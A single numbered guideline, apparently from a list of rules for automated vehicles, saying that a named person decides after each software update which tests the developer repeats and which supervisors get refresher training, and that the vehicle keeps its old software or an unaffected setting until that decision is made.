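10. Someone is responsible for deciding, after each software update, which tests the developer must repeat and which supervisors need a refresher. Until that person has decided, the vehicle keeps the old software or stays at a setting that the update doesn't affect.
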